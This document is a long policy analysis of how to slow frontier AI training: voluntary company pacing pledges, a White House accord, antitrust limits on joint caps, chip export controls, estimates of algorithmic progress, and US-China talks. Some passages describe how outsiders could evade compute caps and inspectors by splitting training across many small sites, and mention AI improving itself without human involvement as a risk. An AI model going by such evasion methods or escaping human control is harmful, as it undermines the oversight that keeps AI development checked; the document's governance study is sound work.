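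Within months, people at the same companies were asking for a slowdown. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that each developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

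OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But Musk expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model wouldn't satisfy a cap on training, because the developer would still have the model and could use it to build the next one.

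Anthropic's proposal is also much weaker than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to keep AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

### The White House Accord

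On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems;
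- give an internal team the job of checking those controls;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent board committee oversee the work and make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

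The Accord sets no limit on training and no penalty for breaking a promise. It establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The Federal Trade Commission might sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that it had an auditor, but a company that openly left the Accord would not face that risk.

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle didn't sign, although they supply much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power. Nvidia did sign, but its promises concern AI models, not whom it sells chips to. The Accord therefore includes companies from all the important parts of the industry, but it doesn't use the power of data-center owners or chipmakers to refuse supply.

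### Why firms break their promises

A developer that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't. A company with no loyalty to the regime will break a cap if:

$$\text{gain from breaking it} > \text{chance of being caught} \times \text{penalty}$$

If a six-month lead is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter violations. Under a voluntary agreement, the main penalty is bad publicity. Even a law may not be enough, because California's frontier AI law limits fines to $1 million per violation.

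Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which argues against letting the industry regulate itself, notes that Anthropic has told investors its potential market is worth $30 trillion. A long slowdown would make those expectations hard to meet. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to put safety before profit, but they would still need to raise money for chips.

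Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, because when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies often become interested in it too. This probably works for hiring evaluators or publishing test results, which are small sacrifices compared with giving up a lead. It is much less likely to make a company skip a training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

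Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that no collective slowdown is needed because customers won't buy dangerous products. Their choices may protect them from a model that deletes their files, but if a training run endangers everyone, most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

Chip sellers have even less reason than developers to support a restriction, because a developer under a cap can still earn money from its existing models, while a chipmaker earns nothing from a chip it refuses to sell. Some of the biggest buyers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips, so Nvidia benefits from finding customers elsewhere, including in the Gulf and China. A large order also gives a seller a financial reason not to look too closely at a buyer such as Megaspeed. As with memory, a seller loses little by refusing a sale only while other buyers are waiting.

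### Antitrust law

American competition law makes a joint slowdown risky even if every company wants one. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices and those whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a cap that rival developers agreed among themselves could look like a limit on output. A court that saw it that way would probably not accept safety as a defense.

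In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society claimed that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be relying on a similar argument.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the public statements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their case may be hard to win, because they might have to show that they would otherwise have had better models. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements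 had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available.

A 2014 antitrust statement by the FTC and the Justice Department allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of AI development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies hadn't replaced them when AI Central wrote about the problem.

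*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made the same objection. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

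Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement. Such a review could make joint testing legally safer, but one expert doubted that the law lets officials accept less competition in return for more safety.

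European law is also a risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. The case is only a partial precedent for AI developers who agree to hold back a dangerous technology, because the carmakers held back one that benefited the public.

A government can avoid most of these problems by imposing the cap itself. Each company would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. American companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the courts protect joint requests to the government.

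### What needs a state

Belfield describes how a government could increase its control over time. Developers would first have to announce large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval before starting, as launch companies do for rockets. Auditors would check data centers, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed its tests. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy enough chips for a large run.

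| Task | What companies can do alone | What a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Slow one developer | Decide to wait | A license for each large run |
| Hold rivals to the same cap | Little, because of antitrust law | A law that applies to all of them |
| Check compliance | Invite evaluators and auditors | The right to enter, demand records and question staff |
| Punish a violation | End contracts, publish the facts | Fines, prosecution and seizure of chips |
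| Stop a developer that never signed | Refuse to supply it | Export controls on every supplier |

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but an evaluator without it can work only while the company allows it. Evaluators would still be valuable because they can see things that outsiders can't. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving its successor.

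If Nvidia alone refuses to sell to a developer, AMD can make the sale, and if the two companies agree to refuse, they may be accused of an illegal boycott. An export control solves both problems, but neither it nor any agreement among companies can stop a government from running its own secret project.

A government's powers help only if it uses them. The Trump administration chose what it calls "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). For now, companies that want a binding cap have no federal regulator to enforce it.

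### Chinese developers and companies that relocate

A regime of companies could admit a Chinese developer without a treaty, as the Seoul commitments did with Zhipu. But it would have little to offer in return. The United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, so American companies couldn't reward it with advanced chips for keeping its promises. Embedded evaluators would need Beijing's permission to work in a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing could order the company to leave the regime.

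Amodei's plan makes Chinese developers less likely to join, because it combines a slowdown with tighter limits on chips and on copying American models. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If Chinese developers stay out, Western data-center owners can refuse to rent to them, but Alibaba would still have its own data centers and Huawei would still sell Chinese chips. Signing up Western companies therefore leaves the same gap in coverage as signing up the supplier countries.

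A company's promise has an advantage over a national law because it can still apply after the company moves abroad. If an American developer moved to Abu Dhabi, its commitments would still formally apply. But the developer could withdraw from them, or its staff could start a new company that had never signed anything.

American export controls would still apply to the new company if it needed Nvidia chips. Few owners could provide enough chips for a run above 10²⁷ FLOP. But a run above 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a few hundred, which the company could buy second-hand or rent from a small data center that belonged to no regime.

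## How long partial coverage lasts

A coalition that covers enough computing power today may not cover enough in two years. Outsiders add chips, and better training methods let them get more out of the chips they have. How long they need to reach a feared capability depends on three numbers:

- K is how many times more compute they would need than they can put into one run today.
- h is the factor by which their compute grows each year.
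- g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, meaning how much less compute a given capability takes.

After t years, their largest run achieves as much as a run (h × g)ᵗ times larger would today. They reach the capability when that number equals K:

$$t = \frac{\ln K}{\ln (h \times g)}$$

Suppose K is 100. Chinese users can probably do a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the capability would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. If outsiders get no more chips (h = 1) and efficiency triples each year (g = 3), they reach it in 4.2 years. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, they reach it in 2.0 years. If efficiency triples and their compute doubles each year (h = 2), they reach it in 2.6 years.

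A larger head start adds little time. Halving the outsiders' compute doubles K, which adds about seven and a half months if g is 3 and less than four months if g is 10. Stopping growth in their compute helps more. Cutting h from 2 to 1 adds 1.6 years if g is 3 and under six months if g is 10. Controlling chips therefore gains the coalition less time when algorithms improve faster.

China's supply roughly doubled in 2026. Even if the coalition cut off every foreign chip, Huawei's output would probably put h at about 1.2 for the next year or two.

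Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap. If g is 10, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ within three years to keep the permitted capability the same. The number of H100s needed to reach the cap in 100 days would then fall from 290,000 to 290.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

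$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

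That figure rests on only twelve Llama models. The first two generations give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but the third gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it measures how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The median is more believable because a few outlier models can distort the average. At one level, the estimated drop is almost 30,000-fold per year, and it is still more than 3,000-fold without Grok 3, an early model trained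 with an enormous amount of compute.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that models trained to reason at length shift some compute from training to inference. Both effects make training look more efficient than it is. But the commenter agreed that 3 times a year, the usual estimate for pre-training alone, was too low. The MIRI researcher expected the least compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier to fall 20-fold by September 2026, and the commenter expected about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

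Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter, gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls 10-fold each year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. It also cites experiments on model designs that imply a fall of only about 2.2-fold a year, though these left out gains from better data and post-training. The table shows what each estimate means if outsiders need 100 times more compute than they have.

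| Estimate | g | Years if h = 1 | Years if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on model designs | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

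The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that somebody already has, including by distillation (training a new model on the output of a stronger one). Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. Catch-up is the right measure for a coalition worried about outsiders copying its members' models, but the catch-up rate is probably too high if nobody has built the feared system yet.

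### What happens if the leaders stop

A halt would take away some of the help outsiders get from the leaders. Outsiders would have no newer models to distill and no proof that the next step was possible. Distillation can save a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of a larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. But outsiders could still copy existing models, including every open-weight model already released.

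Efficiency might also improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing, because some methods help more in larger runs. In the experiments, the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An outsider with a fixed number of chips would miss the extra gains from larger runs. But the researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

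Other evidence suggests progress would continue. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at fixed training compute, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data probably explain this. Developers can keep improving their data without larger training runs.

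Chinese developers may also depend less on American models than many people assume. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation from closed American models accounts for at most a small part of that model's performance. China also has more authors at the leading AI conference than any other country, and they could continue their research whatever the coalition did.

A reasonable guess for g is 3 to 10 under a halt that also restricted research. With h at 1.2, outsiders who needed 100 times more compute would close that gap in 1.9 to 3.6 years. Under a cap near the frontier, members would keep publishing research and selling access to their models, so g would probably be 10 or more and coverage would last less than two years. Automated AI research could shorten both periods, though Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute for experiments might limit the speedup.

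### How far behind outsiders are now

Tests of released models measure more directly how quickly others follow the leaders. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

The gap appears to be somewhat larger in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on short tasks and a model from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warns that these results don't show how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos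 Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

Public tests may make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap on a public test might therefore be a gap of nearly eight months.

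These gaps suggest how long outsiders would take to catch up if the coalition halted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which fits the tests. If both the United States and China paused, they estimate that the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

Chinese companies have kept up despite having much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had less than six months earlier, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. But Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

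A government project could catch up faster than these companies have. Pre-training a model on the scale of Kimi K3 takes roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. China could probably do a run more than 150 times larger by pooling a fifth of the chips available to it. An assessor should therefore base K on the largest run outsiders could do, which may be much larger than any they have done.

Partial coverage lasts even less time for the tool-only rule, because people can break the rule by running a model that someone else trained. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. If members allowed a capable closed model that was safe only because its developer controlled access, a similar open-weight model might appear four to eight months later, and people could run one at home after perhaps a year.

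### Training across many small sites

Outsiders could also use more of their existing chips by spreading one run over many sites. A Chinese project could then use two-fifths of the country's chips instead of the fifth assumed so far. K would fall by half, and the coalition would lose less than four months if g is 10 and h is 1. If the project used every chip at full efficiency, the coalition would lose about eight months, or almost a year and a half if g is 3. In practice, links between distant sites would probably keep the chips below full efficiency.

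Inside the coalition and in host countries, the main cost is to detection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to work together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. With no loss of speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take this many sites:

| H100s at each site | Sites needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 58 |
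| 1,000 | 290 |
| 100 | 2,900 |

Inspectors would need to find only one site and prove what it was doing to expose the violation, and more sites would give them more chances. But each small site is harder to find, which strengthens the case for tracking chips instead, since 290,000 missing chips are equally suspicious wherever they are.

### Signs that coverage is wearing out

The coalition should measure h, g and K again every year, because the estimates are too uncertain to set an expiry date in advance. The most useful measurements would be:

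- **The largest run outsiders could do.** Growth above about 1.2-fold a year in the near term would suggest that foreign chips were getting through or that Chinese production was expanding faster than expected.
- **The least compute needed to reach a fixed score.** In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP set the record for its level. A model that matched it a year later with 3.8 × 10²³ would imply that g was 10. The tests have to stay the same from year to year.
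- **The gap on private tests.** Members should compare outsiders' models with a fixed set of their own older models, since a halt would stop the frontier from moving.
- **The largest run completed across separate sites.** If this approached the cap, inspectors would have to lower the size at which they monitor data centers.

Suppose the coalition starts with K at 100 and expects h × g to be 10, so it plans for two years. After one year K should be 10. If K has fallen to 5 instead, h × g was actually 20, and the coalition has about six months left rather than a year.

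A yearly review could still miss a sudden acceleration. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. It also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of cases where nothing had changed, so an alarm should be investigated before the cap is lowered. The method also needs test scores, which a secret government project wouldn't publish.

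## Whether supplier control can replace Chinese consent

Withholding chips would gain the supplier coalition perhaps two to four years. Supporters of supplier control also expect outsiders to accept limits on AI in exchange for chips, so that the coalition keeps growing until the remaining outsiders are too weak to matter. This could work with Malaysia or Brazil, but China is a harder case because it has its own chips, factories and laboratories.

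### Access to chips as a reward

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make large exports of advanced AI chips conditional on oversight, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear exports. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether each country met them. A country that failed could regain access by complying later.

Belfield would build the agreement in four stages:

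1. Companies report every transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. Reports from six of them (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Auditors check the registry at random. If a chip is missing, its last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Chipmakers build controls into new chips. For example, a server could time how long a chip takes to answer a message, since a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Frankfurt as fast as a chip in Frankfurt can. A second processor could also slow or stop the chip unless it keeps receiving a signed permission.
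4. Members refuse to sell to countries that stay outside.

These rules would cover very little of the chip trade, because fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips. Belfield also thinks the suppliers would have their own reasons to take part. Once they had regulated their own developers, they wouldn't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercut their rules, as a tax haven undercuts other countries' taxes.

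Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay in Lawfare, adds another reward. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use their control over chips to keep non-members from undercutting them. Shared benefits might appeal to a country with no large AI developer, but much less to China, whose models are only months behind the best American ones. A later proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has a narrower aim. According to MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), the proposal's nonproliferation section would keep chips and model weights away from rogue actors whom nobody can deter.

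Chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear industry, which strengthens Belfield's comparison, but the history of nuclear controls is less encouraging for a coalition without China. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the 1968 treaty together, and it let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The Soviet Union also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 test. China kept building weapons and didn't join the treaty until 1992. Because two rivals created these controls together to restrict everyone else, the controls are a poor precedent for suppliers trying to restrain a rival that already has the technology.

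Nuclear inspections also took a long time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries them out, opened in 1957 but had no model agreement for them until the early 1970s. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them into the data centers. But they couldn't count the chips in China without Chinese consent.

### The chips China already has

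Belfield's reward is access to new chips, which is worth less to a country that already has enough for a forbidden training run. Chinese users have about 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The coalition can't add location checks or a cut-off switch to chips already in China, and Huawei won't build either into its own chips for the coalition's benefit.

The coalition could respond by setting a higher cap. At a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, a 100-day run takes about 2.9 million H100s, while a fifth of China's stock is 1.2 million. If denial held the growth of that stock to 1.2-fold a year, a fifth of it would be enough for such a run in almost five years on the best estimate of its current size, or in about two years on the high estimate.

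But a cap of 10²⁸ is about ten times larger than the largest runs of 2026. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the cap wouldn't constrain any member for about 20 months, and meanwhile better algorithms would make a run of that size more dangerous. The supplier coalition can protect a cap against a country with China's chip stock only if the cap is high enough to let the coalition's own members do much larger training runs first.

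A lower limit has the opposite problem, because it stops the members while China continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Denying chips would lengthen that period, but not by much. With h and g again as the yearly growth factors for outsiders' compute and algorithmic efficiency:

$$\text{new catch-up time} = \text{old catch-up time} \times \frac{\ln(h_{\text{before}} \times g)}{\ln(h_{\text{after}} \times g)}$$

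If strict denial cuts h from 2 to 1.2, a six-month American lead grows to a little over seven months if g is 10, and to almost eight and a half if g is 3. President Trump puts the lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That is longer than most tests suggest, but even a one-year lead would grow to only 14 to 17 months.

Belfield can reply that members of the Secure Chips Agreement wouldn't stop developing AI, so they would lose their lead only if supervision slowed them a great deal. This is a good answer for supervised development and for a cap that members haven't reached yet, but not for a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement, which is one reason they want China to stop at the same time.

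### Competition and trust

The United States designed its chip controls to hold China back and places no cap on its own developers, so Beijing has little reason to see a refusal to sell chips as a safety measure. Belfield replies that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile than the existing controls because it would give China a way to get chips again. But no such offer exists today, so no step China took on AI safety would entitle it to Nvidia's best chips.

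Chinese officials object to the controls but support cooperation on safety. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The supplier coalition would fit both descriptions. When he met Trump in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

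The American rule on renting chips abroad had come out three days before that meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. But Beijing's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the omission was unsurprising because Beijing wanted to emphasize the relationship's broader direction.

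These are public statements, some of them in state media, and they don't show what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. They do suggest that China is willing to discuss safety while the chip dispute continues, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that export controls make any safety agreement impossible. But China gives up much less by talking than by admitting inspectors, and it might still refuse inspectors from a country that was trying to weaken its chip industry.

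China may also care less about access to American chips than Belfield assumed in 2024. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The low orders don't show that Chinese companies have enough chips, since Beijing held down imports and the companies rented faster Blackwells abroad. Monitored Blackwells might interest them much more than H200s, but supplying them would be a bigger risk for the coalition if China later threw out the inspectors.

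The order in which countries commit also affects how much the coalition has to offer. Let A be the value to China of the chips and other benefits of joining, S the value to China of the other members' restraint, and F the value of staying free to train above the limit. If the members will restrain themselves only if China does too, China gains by joining when:

$$A + S > F$$

If the members restrain themselves regardless, China gets S without joining, so it gains by joining only if A alone is greater than F. A coalition that adopts a permanent cap before talking to Beijing gives up part of what it could have offered in exchange for China joining, but adopting a cap first is also the clearest way to show that the aim is safety. To get both advantages, the members could try adopting a cap that expires after a year or two unless China joins. S depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks advanced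 AI is. If it saw no danger, it would value American restraint mainly as a chance to get ahead, which it could use only by staying out.

### Retaliation, self-sufficiency and Taiwan

China can retaliate by withholding materials. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In September 2026, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels". China also threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after the November rule on rented chips.

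Withholding rare earths wouldn't give China more chips, so it wouldn't directly reduce the coalition's coverage, but it could split the members. China could restrict supplies to all five countries and then exempt the first one that resumed sales of lithography machines or memory. The coalition could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to share its stockpiles and compensate whichever member China singled out. It could also threaten China with a wider chip embargo, since the Chinese economy is much more exposed to a chip shortage than the American one.

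American politics may be an easier target. Washington and Beijing have a trade truce until January 10, 2027, plans to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and a Chinese promise to buy American coal. According to the Straits Times, Trump also wants China to buy more from American farmers. An administration that values these deals has a reason to protect them by relaxing chip controls, as it did in 2025 when it suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. The coalition could sustain denial more easily if Congress wrote the controls into law so that the president couldn't trade them away.

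Trump has argued that pressure speeds up Chinese chipmaking. In KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he says that he would accept selling China no chips, but that then "they'll make them themselves". Belfield had already answered this objection in 2024, replying that the existing controls gave China the same incentive and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. The first point still holds. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 even when Washington allows them, so selling more chips would probably not persuade it to stop building its own. China is also still years if not decades from matching Nvidia, but it could probably exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP with its own chips in 2027 or 2028.

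The possible effect on Taiwan is more serious and harder to estimate. If China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories. This effect is limited because a war would also threaten the many other chips China still buys from the island. Fear of American AI could be a stronger motive for war. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and encourage a country to strike first. If the Chinese government expected the United States to gain such a system soon while denying China the means to build one, it might prefer to go to war before that happened rather than face defeat afterward.

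That fear depends partly on what the coalition does with its own chips. Beijing has reason to worry if members deny China chips while they keep building ever more powerful systems, but much less reason if they stay under a cap that China can check. Supplier control is therefore safer as part of a restriction that also binds members than as a way to win a race, even if members withhold the same equipment.

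Beijing may also want concessions over Taiwan in return for cooperation. Global Times reports that Xi told Trump in November to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The coalition depends on Taiwan's factories more than on those of any other member, so if the United States gave up Taiwan's security to get China's agreement, it could lose control of the supply chain.

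### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. At the summit they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These terms appear in both Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither account mentions limits on chips or training.

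The United States and China don't fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. More importantly, nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

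Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, at a regional summit in Shenzhen. The most specific result was an unwritten understanding, which Bessent described afterwards, that a human must be involved in any major military action. By the end of November neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

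The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to The Straits Times, the two sides have agreed in principle only to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, and its scope remains unclear. The leaders also left the chip controls and the future of the trade truce unresolved. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

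None of this restricts an AI developer in either country. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested to the Straits Times that the test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. For an AI restriction, the first useful arrangement might be an agreed list of incidents to report, because each government would have to learn what its own developers were doing. Exchanging figures on chips and allowing trial inspections would be much bigger steps. Trump rejected brakes in September and promised guardrails in November, which shows that the American position can change quickly and could be reversed just as quickly.

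### Chinese consent and supplier control together

If China did agree to a restriction, supplier control would still be useful against everyone else. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each checks the other with its own inspectors and intelligence agencies. If rewards and sanctions fail to persuade another country to join, the coalition disrupts any superintelligence project there.

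*The Coalition* compares this plan to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI prefers this comparison to nuclear nonproliferation, which tries to stop a dangerous technology from spreading but lets the leading powers keep it, whereas a halt has to stop the leading powers too. MIRI expects a coalition to form if one of the two governments becomes fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about its safety.

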